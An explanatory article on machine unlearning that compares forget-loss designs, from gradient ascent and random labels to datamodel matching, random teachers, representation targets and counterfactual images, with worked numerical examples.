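# Machine unlearning by matching forgotten data to counterfactual references

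## What unlearning must achieve and how its loss is written

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. Privacy law motivated most of the early work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Researchers have since applied unlearning to copyrighted books, mislabelled or poisoned training data, and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

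The forget set contains the training examples, or the facts about some target, whose influence unlearning must remove. The retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The original model is the model before unlearning, trained on all the data. The retrained model is trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. It is the usual standard of comparison because the forget set never influenced it.

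Retraining is a valid way to unlearn, as Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attribute-to-Delete*, but it takes a lot of computation. Pretraining Meta's language model Llama2-7b took over 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of computation on one graphics processor), while Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, used about one GPU-hour to make it forget the Harry Potter books. Deletion requests also keep arriving, and each would require another retraining run. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) add in *Position* that, for the largest models, the original training pipeline or a detailed record of where the data came from may no longer be available. Most methods therefore briefly train the original model further to try to approximate the model that retraining would have produced.

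### The two-part objective

That further training needs a loss, a number that the optimiser pushes down by adjusting the model's weights. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compare twelve methods and write the common problem as

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the weights. The forget loss is low when the model treats the forget set in the desired way, and the retain loss is low when behaviour elsewhere has survived. The number λ sets the price of damage. At λ = 0 nothing protects the rest of the model, and at a very large λ the optimiser does best by hardly touching the original. The same formula turns up for models that reason step by step, in *CiPO*, by Li, Chen and Ding (2026), and for models that read images as well as text, in *CUSE*, by Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026). The methods differ in what they put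 into the two slots.

Two quantities often fill those slots. The first is cross-entropy, the standard training loss. When there is a single right answer, it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer. For example, if the next word in a text is "magic", a model that assigns "magic" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is 4.61.

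The second is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares two whole distributions instead of looking at one right answer. If q is the reference, the distribution that the model should match, and p is the model's own, then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(i) · ln( q(i) / p(i) )

with the sum running over all possible answers i. Take three possible next words, "magic", "art" and "law". The model gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The three terms are −0.21, 1.08 and 0.33, so the divergence is about 1.20. It falls to zero when the model's distribution equals the reference, and it cannot fall further. Cross-entropy against a full distribution is this divergence plus the entropy of the reference, a decomposition that *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) uses in a proof. Here the entropy is 0.90 and the cross-entropy 2.09. With a fixed reference the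 entropy never changes, so lowering one quantity lowers the other.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in the same example changes it to 1.37. Ding and colleagues put the reference first, which heavily penalizes the model for giving low probability to a word that is likely under the reference. *Certifying the Right to Be Forgotten* (2025) puts the model's prediction first and compares it with a uniform distribution.

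*Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes a typical choice for the two quantities, with ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set and KL divergence toward a reference on the forget set. Its optimiser combines the two gradients by its own rule instead of using a fixed λ. Many other methods use no reference.

### Training away from an answer

The simplest forget loss is cross-entropy with its sign reversed. Minimizing it is gradient ascent on ordinary cross-entropy, which makes the right answer on each forgotten example less and less likely.

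Every halving of the right answer's probability improves the objective by the same 0.69, whether the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001, so training has no natural stopping point. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) adds that the model can reduce this probability by lowering the right word's score or by raising the scores of other words, and the loss does not specify which other words. The loss also pushes hardest where the probability is already low. The push on the right word's raw score is 1 − p, where p is that word's probability, so a firmly memorised word at 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, while a word already down at 0.001 gets a push of 0.999.

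*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports a run with this loss and no retain term. Loss on the retain set rose sharply within tens of steps, the score for general usefulness fell to 0.000, and the model produced noise. Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, reports a gentler run of 50 steps on news articles. It left the model working but raised average loss almost as much on the retained articles (from 0.76 to 2.02) as on the forgotten ones (from 0.58 to 1.87).

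Eldan and Russinovich use an example to show what goes wrong when a language model is penalised for predicting the text it should forget. Harry Potter walks up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is ___", and the next word in the book is "Harry". A model can fill that blank without training on the novels, because the sentence has already named the speaker. Penalising "Harry" there damages the model's understanding of the words "my name is" without removing its knowledge of the plot. Most words in any text are similarly predictable from general knowledge of the language.

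Their second example has the opposite problem. For the sentence "Harry Potter's two best friends are ___", the original model puts almost all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione". Push "Ron" down for long enough and "Hermione" takes its place. The loss needs a plausible alternative, so Eldan and Russinovich ask what a model that had never trained on the books would have predicted at each word. (Their method gets its answers largely by swapping the names for generic ones.)

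The loss on a forgotten example should rise only to the level it would have under a retrained model, but that level is unknown and differs between examples. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "missing targets" problem. For some examples, the level may be no higher than before, because the retain set contains similar examples from which a retrained model would learn the same thing. Yao illustrates overshooting with invented numbers in which a memorised answer starts at a loss of 0.4 per word, while comparable answers that the model never saw have losses between 1.4 and 2.2. The probability per word should therefore fall from about 67% to between 25% and 11%. Gradient ascent raises the loss through this range and beyond it. Adding a retain loss can stop the rise, but the stopping point depends on the balance between the two losses, and there is no reason to expect it to match the retrained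 model.

Training on random wrong labels seems like an improvement because it at least gives the model a target. For image classifiers, *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) gives the loss as the cross-entropy on a forgotten image, with a label drawn at random from all the incorrect ones, plus λ times the ordinary loss on the retain set. If a new label is drawn each time, the ideal solution in a ten-class problem assigns a probability of one ninth to each wrong class and zero to the true one.

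A model retrained without one photograph of a cat among thousands still recognises cats, and probably the one in that photograph. *FaLW* (2026) therefore sets the target confidence for a forgotten image to the model's confidence on unseen images of the same class, and treats anything lower as over-forgetting.

Even when a whole class is removed, the retrained model's mistakes on that class follow a pattern. In *Debiasing Machine Unlearning with Counterfactual Examples*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) retrained a classifier without the rabbits in CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The retrained model labelled 37% of the rabbits as hamsters, 26% as mice and 19% as squirrels. Random labelling would put about 3% in those three classes combined. Chen and colleagues argue that teaching a model to label rabbits as eagles may force it to rely on superficial features that rodents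 and birds share, which would harm its performance on the retained classes.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

These losses lack a reference. Much of the work that supplies one uses the term "counterfactual" for it, but the term has at least three meanings in this literature.

"Counterfactual" can mean an altered input. Chen and colleagues use the term for an image with the smallest change that makes the classifier give a different answer. Ding and colleagues replace the face in a photograph and keep the hair, clothes and background, so that the picture no longer identifies the person.

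Elsewhere, "counterfactual" means an invented answer. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, describe methods that keep the question and train the model on a false answer, such as that the novelist Stephen King was born in Beijing. The forget loss is then plain cross-entropy on that answer.

"Counterfactual" can also describe the model that would have existed without the data. Yoon and colleagues use the word this way when they call the retrained model the "counterfactual model", as do Georgiev and colleagues when they refer to the "counterfactual value" of a loss.

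Papers easily conflate these meanings. Li and colleagues describe their counterfactual answers as what the model would say had it never encountered the knowledge, but their procedure instructs the original model to write an answer with the facts changed and then reasoning that leads to it. A model that had never seen the data would have no reason to give that particular false answer. It might spread its guesses over many answers. It might, as Yoon and colleagues note, make something up, or give the true answer because the same fact appears elsewhere in the retain set.

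Altered inputs come closer to the retrained model, at least in the one direct comparison available. Among the rabbit images that Chen and colleagues examined, the retrained classifier put 73% in the same class as their altered versions. With a hundred possible classes, that is strong agreement for a substitute that takes little compute. On the other 27%, a method could match its altered input perfectly and still differ from the retrained model.

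### Removing examples or removing knowledge

The retrained model has served as the ideal so far, but whether it should depends on what someone wants removed. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, April 2026) proposes separate names for two goals. "Untraining" removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. "Unlearning", in the paper's stricter use, removes all of the knowledge or behaviour that those examples represent, including what the model learned from examples outside the forget set.

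The ideal model for untraining is one trained on everything except the forget set. The ideal model for unlearning also leaves out every other example of the behaviour, since the forget set may be a small sample of them. The two models are the same when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour.

How much untraining and unlearning can differ depends on memorisation. Triantafillou and colleagues use a standard score for it: the probability that a model gives an example its training label when the example was in the training data, minus the same probability when it was not. If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair", models trained on it may well answer "chair" and models not trained on it almost never will, so the score is close to one and untraining should change the prediction. An ordinary, correctly labelled cat photograph scores near zero, so untraining it means leaving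 the model as it is, whereas using it to unlearn the concept of cats would require a drastic change.

The tests of success differ accordingly. Training involves chance, so the formal definition of untraining compares distributions of models. For any set of possible models, the probability that untraining produces a model in the set may be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus a small δ, and the same must hold with the two swapped. When ε and δ are near zero, the two procedures are hard to tell apart by their results. A model that meets this definition can still get a forgotten example right if the retrained model does too. Membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data, is a reasonable check on untraining. It is the wrong check when the goal is to remove a dangerous skill, because a model can show no trace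 of the examples in the forget set and still have the skill. The natural check for that goal is to test the model on examples of the behaviour that were never in the forget set.

Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter definition has limits. Often nobody can list every training example of a behaviour, so nobody can build the ideal model, even in principle. Some abilities, such as detecting edges in images, come from so much of the data that it makes little sense to remove the examples that produced them.

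The naming is not settled either. In a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Yoon and colleagues also want to split the field, but they would keep "machine unlearning" for the deletion of specified data and call the rest suppression, editing or refusal. Triantafillou and colleagues call that deletion untraining. Most papers use "unlearning" for all of these.

The Harry Potter experiment shows how easily the goals of unlearning can be confused. Eldan and Russinovich state their aim as imitating a model retrained without the books, but to find replacement words they ask what a model that does not know who Harry Potter is would say. These are different models, because a web training set without the novels would still contain reviews, film pages and fan fiction, and a model retrained on it would very likely know who Ron and Hermione are.

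## Choosing what forgotten data should resemble

A forget loss with a reference needs target values before training starts, either a probability for every possible answer or a vector for some internal layer. A model retrained without the forgotten data would supply the right values, but anyone who had that model could use it instead of unlearning. Researchers therefore estimate its output or use a substitute that takes less compute.

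### The missing targets problem

Gradient ascent raises the loss on every forgotten example, even where retraining would leave it unchanged. In a blog post on their work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues cite a line from Harry Potter: "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more". Many other books contain similar sentences, so a model that was never trained on the novels might predict it just as well. Loss can also rise on examples that nobody asked to remove, if the forget set contained the images or sentences most similar to them.

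Georgiev and colleagues studied the missing targets problem in SCRUB, a method that pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original model's while preserving the others. Using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they fitted a bell curve to the outputs of retrained models on each image and tracked how likely SCRUB's outputs were under that curve during training. Images reached the right range at different times, and many in the forget set later left it, so no single stopping point suited them all.

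How far the loss on forgotten data should rise depends largely on what stays in the retain set. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), in *CoUn*, retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier without any trucks, and it labelled 69% of the trucks as automobiles, 13% as airplanes and 13% as ships. When they instead removed a random tenth of the training images, the retrained classifier still recognised 97% of the forgotten trucks. An unlearned model with zero accuracy on trucks would therefore match the retrained classifier in the first experiment but be far from it in the second.

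In *Towards Aligned Data Forgetting via Twin Machine Unlearning*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured this error for several methods. In a separate experiment for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they removed 100 random images from that class and compared every unlearned model with a retrained one. The table gives their averages for ResNet-18, a common image network.

| Method | Accuracy on forgotten images | Average gap to retrained model (points) | Distance between outputs |
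|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 86.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Further training on retained images | 100% | 13.1 | 0.58 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.6% | 76.3 | 0.72 |
| Random labels | 0% | 86.9 | 1.25 |
| Incompetent teacher | 91.5% | 8.0 | 0.71 |
| Twin Machine Unlearning | 90.8% | 4.2 | 0.49 |

The retrained model classified 86.9% of the forgotten images correctly, slightly more than its 85.3% on test images. Further training on retained images left accuracy on the forget set at 100%, so by this measure the model forgot nothing, but it still ended far closer to the retrained model than random labelling did. The gap column averages the sizes of the gaps for the ten classes. The incompetent teacher's accuracy was too high on some classes and too low on others, so its gap is 8.0 even though its mean accuracy is only 4.6 points too high.

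### Estimating the retrained model's predictions

The method that Georgiev and colleagues propose, datamodel matching, begins with a thought experiment. Suppose someone handed over the retrained model's raw scores on a sample of images, without its weights. Brief fine-tuning could then minimise the squared difference

L(θ) = ‖ f(x; θ) − f_retrained(x) ‖²

over the whole forget set and some retained images. One formula now fills both slots of the objective, since every image has a target.

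With scores from a model that had actually been retrained, this "oracle matching" came close to the retrained model even on images outside the sample, using less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Retraining from scratch took more than 60% of its usual time to do as well on the forget set. A sample of retained images equal to about 4% of the training data was enough. Once the scores for an image reached their targets, they usually stayed there, so the stopping time mattered much less than it did for SCRUB.

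A small linear experiment by the same group shows why the forgotten examples have to appear in the loss. It used 100 data points in 400 dimensions, five of them to be forgotten. Matching the retrained model on the retained points alone made almost no progress, because those points span less than 0.01% of the required change in the weights. Combining gradient ascent on the forgotten points with descent on the others moved quickly in the right direction and then diverged. Matching on all the points converged, usually faster than ordinary training on the retained points. Ordinary training did slightly better when the regularisation (a penalty on large weights) was very strong and every step used all the data.

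In practice the retrained scores have to come from a prediction. A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts a model's score on one image from the list of examples in its training set, with one coefficient per example. Deleting the forget set subtracts its coefficients:

predicted score = current score − Σ (coefficients of the forgotten examples)

As an invented example, suppose a photograph of a dog has a score of 6.0, and 1.5 of that comes from the photograph being in the training set. Deleting it alone gives a target of 4.5. If the forget set also contains nine similar photographs that contribute 0.2 each, the target falls to 2.7. Georgiev and colleagues found that an image's own coefficient was enough when the forget set was random. For coherent groups, such as dogs facing the same way, they also needed the coefficients that link one image to another. Real deletion requests are probably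 more like the coherent groups.

The coefficients came from training 20,000 CIFAR-10 models on random halves of the data and regressing the models' outputs on the examples each had seen. The compute figures exclude this work, on the grounds that one set of datamodels serves many requests. Unlearning was also effective with 1,000 models. An approximation called TRAK needed about a thousandth of the compute of the full regression, and its results were worse but still better than those of earlier methods. But even efficient attribution methods need at least about as much compute as training the original model, so retraining would be simpler for a single request.

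Georgiev and colleagues tested nine forget sets from CIFAR-10, three random and six coherent, and three from a subset of ImageNet. For each image, they compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Datamodel matching came closer to the retrained outputs than any earlier method they tried. On the nine CIFAR-10 sets, its overall accuracy stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%, while gradient ascent fell as low as 10.9% and SCRUB as low as 81.6%. The retrained models scored between 88.3% and 88.5%, so the matched models were about one percentage point more accurate, which is still a mismatch with the reference. The worst mismatches were on retained images, perhaps because fine-tuning undid some of the original overfitting.

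The method is harder to scale to language models because it needs a prediction for every class score, and a language model has a score for each of tens of thousands of possible next words.

Twin Machine Unlearning tries to predict only whether the retrained model would classify each forgotten image correctly. To get training data for this prediction, Niu and colleagues build a second unlearning problem with a known answer. They fine-tune the original model on a set of test images to produce a "twin". The original model was not trained on those images, so it can serve as the twin's retrained model, and running it on them shows which ones a model classifies correctly without having trained on them.

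A small neural network then learns to predict these results from three features. The first is the distance from an image to its nearest neighbours in the retain set. The second is how much the model's output changes when an attacker slightly perturbs the image, since images near a class boundary are easier to push across it. The third is a fresh network's loss on the image after training for only one or two epochs (passes through the data). The predictor sorts the forget set into "easy" and "hard" images, and unlearning raises the loss on the hard images while keeping it low on the easy ones.

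In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the predictor was right for about 89% of the forgotten images. This is only slightly better than labelling every image "easy", which would have been right for 86.9% of them, the share that the retrained model classified correctly. The method also gives the hard images no target and only raises their loss, as gradient ascent does. It did come closest to the retrained model on all three datasets in the paper, including one of celebrity faces, where its average gap was 3 points, compared with 10.7 for the incompetent teacher.

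A small model can also estimate the reference. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) trains one on a small support set and uses it as a teacher, a model whose outputs another model learns to imitate. Stopping the teacher's training anywhere between 30% and 99% accuracy on that set made little difference to the final result, so a rough teacher may be good enough.

### Untrained teachers and suppressed labels

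The cheapest teacher has learned nothing at all. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, use a network with random weights as an "incompetent teacher" for the forget set and the original model as a competent one for everything else. The student starts as a copy of the original model, and its loss on an example x is

L(x) = (1 − u) · KL(competent ‖ student) + u · KL(incompetent ‖ student)

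with u equal to 1 for a forgotten example and 0 for a retained one. In the main experiments the student trained for one epoch on the forget set and 30% of the retain set, which made the method about 70 times faster than retraining.

The same paper contains a good argument against matching its target exactly. If someone removes the Boeings from a class of aeroplanes, a retrained model should still classify most Boeings as aeroplanes. A model that consistently classifies them as mushrooms reveals that somebody tried to hide them, which Chundawat and colleagues call the Streisand effect. Yet a student that matched the random teacher exactly would spread its predictions over all classes, including mushrooms.

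Similar retained images seem to prevent this in practice. When the forget set was all the babies in a "people" class, the original model classified 93% of them as people, the retrained model 82% and the student 77%. The retain set still included boys, girls, men and women, and one epoch is too short to erase what the babies share with them. Accuracy on rockets, which have fewer similar images among the vehicles, fell from 82% to 2%, compared with 3% for the retrained model. On 50 random samples to be forgotten from medical recordings of seizures, the student scored 74% and the retrained model 70%, while training on random labels led to 30%.

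Other measurements in the paper show differences between the student and the retrained model. When the student had to forget a whole CIFAR-10 class, its accuracy on that class was 4% to 10%, compared with zero for the retrained model, because a random teacher gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 10%. A membership inference attack gave the forgotten rocket images an average probability of being training data of 0.52 under the retrained model and 0.00 under the student. Chundawat and colleagues count the lower number as better, but it overshoots if the goal is to match the retrained model.

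They also tried a teacher trained for one epoch on half the retained data, which should resemble the retrained model more closely. They measured the gap to the retrained model with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The gap shrank from 0.04 to 0.02 for rockets but grew from 0.04 to 0.08 for mushrooms. The speed advantage over retraining dropped from about 70-fold to 20-fold. Two classes are too few to tell whether the extra training is worthwhile.

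*RKLU* (Kumar, Nadimi and Gogineni, 2026) needs neither a teacher nor any retained data. It takes the original model's prediction for a forgotten example, sets the probability of the true label to zero, and divides that probability equally among the other classes. The forget loss is the KL divergence from this edited distribution to the model's current one. Suppose the original model gives a rabbit photograph 0.96 for rabbit, 0.02 for hamster, 0.01 for mouse, 0.006 for squirrel and 0.004 for eagle. Each of the other four classes receives another 0.24, so the target is roughly 0.26 for hamster, 0.25 for mouse, 0.25 for squirrel and 0.24 for eagle. The four classes keep their original order, but hamster, which was five times as likely as eagle before the edit, is now only slightly more likely.

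The zero is correct for whole classes, and the method did well on them. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to zero on the forgotten class and was 66.5% on the rest, compared with 66.3% for a retrained model and 12.9% after gradient ascent. Removing a subclass was harder, with accuracy on retained data at 73.0%, almost ten points below a retrained model's.

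CoUn's retrained model still recognised 97% of trucks, which suggests that zero accuracy is the wrong target for individual images. Forgetting 500 random CIFAR-10 images cut ResNet-18's test accuracy from 95.3% to 82.5% and the smaller MobileNetV2's from 94.2% to 70.2%. Kumar and colleagues treat low accuracy on those 500 images as success. But a retrained model would probably be about as accurate on them as on test images, so ResNet-18's 80% accuracy on them was already too low.

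The table below, again with invented figures, illustrates how much these choices matter. The first row gives the probabilities that a model retrained without rabbits might assign to a rabbit photograph. The last column gives the KL divergence from that row to each possible target. The counterfactual target represents what the original model might predict if the photograph were altered to no longer show a rabbit.

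| Target | Hamster | Mouse | Squirrel | Eagle | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| True label suppressed | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Near-certain eagle | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 3.18 |

A confident wrong label is by far the worst target here. The counterfactual target is only slightly better than the uniform one because it is overconfident about the hamster. If it were even more confident, at (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05), its divergence would be 0.35 and the uniform target would be better.

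The uniform target does worse when there are more than four classes. In a 100-class problem, it spreads probability over the 99 remaining classes, most of which the retrained model rules out, and its divergence rises to 3.40, worse than the eagle. Suppressing the true label gives a divergence of about 2.6. The counterfactual target stays at 0.15 as long as it adds no probability to the irrelevant classes. An informative reference therefore helps more when there are more classes.

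### Where forgotten data sits inside the model

A model can match a reference in its outputs while its internal layers still carry the forgotten information. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports that the incompetent teacher reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero for eight of ten classes and to below 20% for the other two. A relearning attack from earlier work then restored accuracy to between 70% and 98%. *RULER* (2026) adapted the random teacher to tabular data and found that it passed the output tests at every size of forget set. But when 1% of the data was to be forgotten, the random teacher moved the internal representations of the forgotten records further from those of the retained records than any of four other methods did.

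Some researchers therefore choose a reference for the representation, the vector that a network computes from an input before producing its output. In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, Seo, Kim and Han first looked at where a model places images from a class it has never seen. The images were scattered among the known classes, mostly near the ones they resembled. After the model was trained on the new class, they formed a separate cluster. Unlearning should reverse this by moving the forgotten images back among the retained ones.

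Their measure, dimensional alignment, takes the main directions in which the retained representations vary and asks how much of the forgotten representations lies along them. If F holds the forgotten representations as columns and U the main retained directions, then

DA = ‖ F Fᵀ U Uᵀ ‖ / ‖ F Fᵀ ‖

where the bars denote the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). With one forgotten image at the point (3, 4) and retained images that vary only along the horizontal axis, DA is 3/5, or 0.6. At (4, 3) it would be 0.8.

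On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, DA was 0.79 in the retrained model and 0.34 in the original. DA was also higher in the retrained models on CIFAR-100 (0.74 against 0.50), on Tiny ImageNet (0.73 against 0.59), and when a subclass was removed (0.84 against 0.48).

Seo and colleagues train the model to raise DA and add a second loss on its outputs. This loss removes the forgotten class from the model's prediction and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. On the rabbit photograph above, rescaling the original model's remaining probabilities gives (0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10), only 0.03 from the retrained model's prediction. The invented numbers suit this rule, since a confident model's remaining probabilities may not be so informative. But the rule does keep their proportions, which equal redistribution nearly erases. The method alternates epochs of forgetting with epochs of ordinary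 training on retained images.

The resulting model matched the retrained model's DA of 0.79 on CIFAR-10, but this is weak evidence because training targeted that value directly. Better evidence came from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen representations to see what they still contain. It recognised the forgotten class 66.4% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the retrained model and 92.9% for the original. Even a network that has never seen a class evidently computes features that can distinguish it from others.

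CoUn aims for the same arrangement without using the forget set. It uses a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images. Some of the images it pushes apart belong to the same class, so each class spreads out and begins to overlap with similar classes. Ordinary training on the correct labels keeps the representations of retained images in place, but not those of the forgotten trucks, which drift toward the automobiles.

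In the experiment that removed all trucks, the shares of trucks that CoUn assigned to each class differed from the retrained model's by 0.33 percentage points on average. Further training on the retained images, with no contrastive loss, gave a difference of 0.65 points. For random forgetting, the differences were 0.19 points for CoUn and 0.32 for further training alone. Khalil and colleagues have a sensible reference, but on this test the simplest baseline also comes close to matching it.

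RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a widely used method for language models, gives up on resemblance to anything. As *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) sets it out, the loss is

L = E_forget ‖ h(x) − c · u ‖² + α · E_retain ‖ h(x) − h_original(x) ‖²

where h(x) is the representation at a chosen layer, u is a random direction of length one, c sets how far along it the target lies, and E denotes an average over the data. The same target applies to every word of every forgotten text. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) objects that this collapses all of them to a single point, and proposes removing only the part of a representation that helps to predict the next word.

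The fixed length c is another weakness, because representations differ in size. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive variant that scales the target to the length of the original representation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a random direction gives no control over meaning. It substitutes a vector of random plus and minus ones, so any selectivity must come from the importance weights it adds for each feature. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), RMU acts largely along the directions in which representations vary most, and changes there are easy to reverse. It proposes applying the forget loss only to the minor directions.

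A random vector is a poor imitation of a retrained model, but unlearning doesn't always require such an imitation. On four-option questions about dangerous biology, a model without the knowledge should score 25%, the rate of random guessing. *Forget What Comes Next* treats this score as a target known in advance. The missing targets problem is much milder for these questions than for a person's photographs.

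### Should forgotten data move closer or further away?

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, seem to want the opposite of what Seo and colleagues want. Their method, CLReg, adds a contrastive term to some other method's forget loss. It computes representations for a forgotten passage f, for a paraphrase of it f⁺, and for a retained passage r. For one such trio the term is

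−2τ · ln σ( ( s(f, f⁺) − s(f, r) ) / τ )

where s is cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite ones), σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts. The term is small when the forgotten passage resembles its paraphrase much more than it resembles the retained passage. Minimising it gathers the forgotten material into a group of its own and pushes the group away from everything else.

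Mathematically, a model could satisfy both papers' aims at once, because DA depends only on directions and not on where the data lies along them. For example, if the retained representations lie around (5, 0) and vary horizontally, a forgotten one at (−5, 0) has a perfect DA of 1 and a cosine similarity of −1.

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning should match a retrained model's representations. Seo and colleagues and Khalil and colleagues both saw retrained classifiers place forgotten images among similar retained ones, and CLReg would pull those neighbours apart. Tang and Khanna accept this but reject the view that representations should stay close to a retrained model's. They argue that overlap between forgotten and retained material makes it hard to erase the former without damaging the latter.

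The results give the argument some support. CLReg improved the overall scores of five unlearning methods in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark. The benchmarks covered invented author biographies, news, books and hazardous knowledge. For SimNPO, one of the five methods, CLReg cut a measure of overlap on news articles from 92.2 to 11.1 and raised the overall score from 0.461 to 0.572. It also made the material SimNPO removed harder to recover; without CLReg, 32 steps of relearning recovered more than half of it.

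An isolated cluster could in principle reveal the forgotten data to anyone who can inspect the model's internals, much as consistently wrong answers reveal it in the outputs. In one setting, a membership leakage score, where zero is best, fell from 62.0 to 3.7, which suggests that at least the outputs did not reveal which data had been forgotten.

The two sets of experiments can't show which reference is better, because one used image classifiers and the other used language models, with no dataset or score in common. The choice probably depends on the goal. Someone who asks a company to delete a few photographs wants the model that would have existed without them, and that model would represent the photographs much like similar images. The case for separation is stronger when the data is dangerous knowledge that the model might regain.

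### Requests that arrive in sequence

All of these references describe a single deletion. Suppose Ana's records leave a training set in March and Ben's in June. The usual reference for the June model is one retrained without either of them. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) instead propose that the reference for Ben's request be the model that the same procedure would have produced if his records had never been in the training set, with Ana's deletion handled exactly as it was.

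The choice of reference matters for certified unlearning, which mathematically guarantees that the released model is hard to distinguish from its reference. These methods add random noise to hide remaining traces of the deleted data. The usual reference excludes every record deleted so far, so each request widens the gap that the procedure has to cover and requires more noise or computation. The new reference differs from the actual history only by the current group. Benarroch and colleagues prove that a fixed number of training steps per request is then enough, and that the noise and performance loss stay bounded however many requests arrive.

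Ana's guarantee still holds after Ben leaves. From March onward, her reference and the real model go through the same updates on the same data, and identical processing cannot make them easier to tell apart. But Ana's and Ben's guarantees are separate, and together they do not ensure that the June model resembles one trained without either person's data.

The argument also assumes that deletion requests are independent. If Ben asked for deletion only because Ana did, he would have made no request in a world without Ana's data, so a reference that keeps his request doesn't match that world. Dependent requests need a joint guarantee. The owner must also withdraw the old model at each release, because comparing two versions can expose what changed between them. The owner must keep no hidden records of deleted data.

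The proof covers losses with a single minimum, and the experiments used logistic regression on handwritten characters. Deep networks have no such guarantee yet. Georgiev and colleagues tested datamodel matching only on single requests, and think it plausible that the precomputed coefficients would no longer fit the model after many requests.

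## Matching images to altered images in a classifier

Suppose someone edits a photograph of a rabbit until a classifier labels it a hamster. The classifier's response to the edited photograph can then serve as the reference for the original. Chen and colleagues developed this idea most fully in 2024, using one loss on the model's outputs, another on its internal representations, and two more to protect what the model should retain.

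*Boundary Unlearning* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from a separate group, uses a simpler version. It adds noise to each forgotten image in the direction that raises the model's loss, and checks which wrong class the original model then predicts. It then trains the model to give the unaltered image that label. Because the noisy image supplies only a label, the target carries no information about how confident the model should be or which other classes came close.

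The 2024 method grew out of the rabbit experiment described earlier. Of the rabbits that the retrained model classified as hamsters, mice or squirrels, 73% were put in the same class as their altered images. Always guessing "hamster" would have been right for 45%, so the altered images carry information about individual rabbits.

Some of the agreement arises because Chen and colleagues take their replacement material only from the rabbit's group, one of the groups into which CIFAR-100 sorts its classes. The other classes in that group are hamsters, mice, shrews and squirrels. A random pick among those four would agree about 25% of the time, so 73% is less striking than it would be with a free choice among a hundred classes.

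### Building the altered image

For photographs, Chen and colleagues use a generator that Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues designed in *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) to explain why a classifier chose one class over another. The generator needs a photograph to change, such as one of a rabbit, and at least one "distractor" photograph from another class, such as one of a hamster.

The generator runs both photographs through most of the network, stopping after the last layer that reduces the image's resolution. In the original experiments, this produced a 7 × 7 grid of cells for each photograph, each cell a list of numbers describing one patch of the image. The generator then tries replacing each of the rabbit's 49 cells with each of the hamster's 49, a total of 2,401 swaps. It keeps the swap that most raises the predicted probability of "hamster" and repeats until the classifier's prediction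 changes.

Left to itself, this search might replace a rabbit's foot with a hamster's ear. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore score each swap by

ln(probability of the new class) + 0.4 · ln(probability that the two cells show the same part)

A second network, trained without labels, estimates whether the parts match. To save time, the generator tests only the 10% of swaps whose parts match best. It can also take cells from several distractor photographs at once.

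On photographs of birds, the new generator needed 3.9 swaps on average to change the decision, while an earlier method needed 5.5. The two cells in a swap showed the same labelled body part 35% of the time, up from 8%. Most swaps still didn't match body parts, partly because about a third of the chosen cells contained no labelled part.

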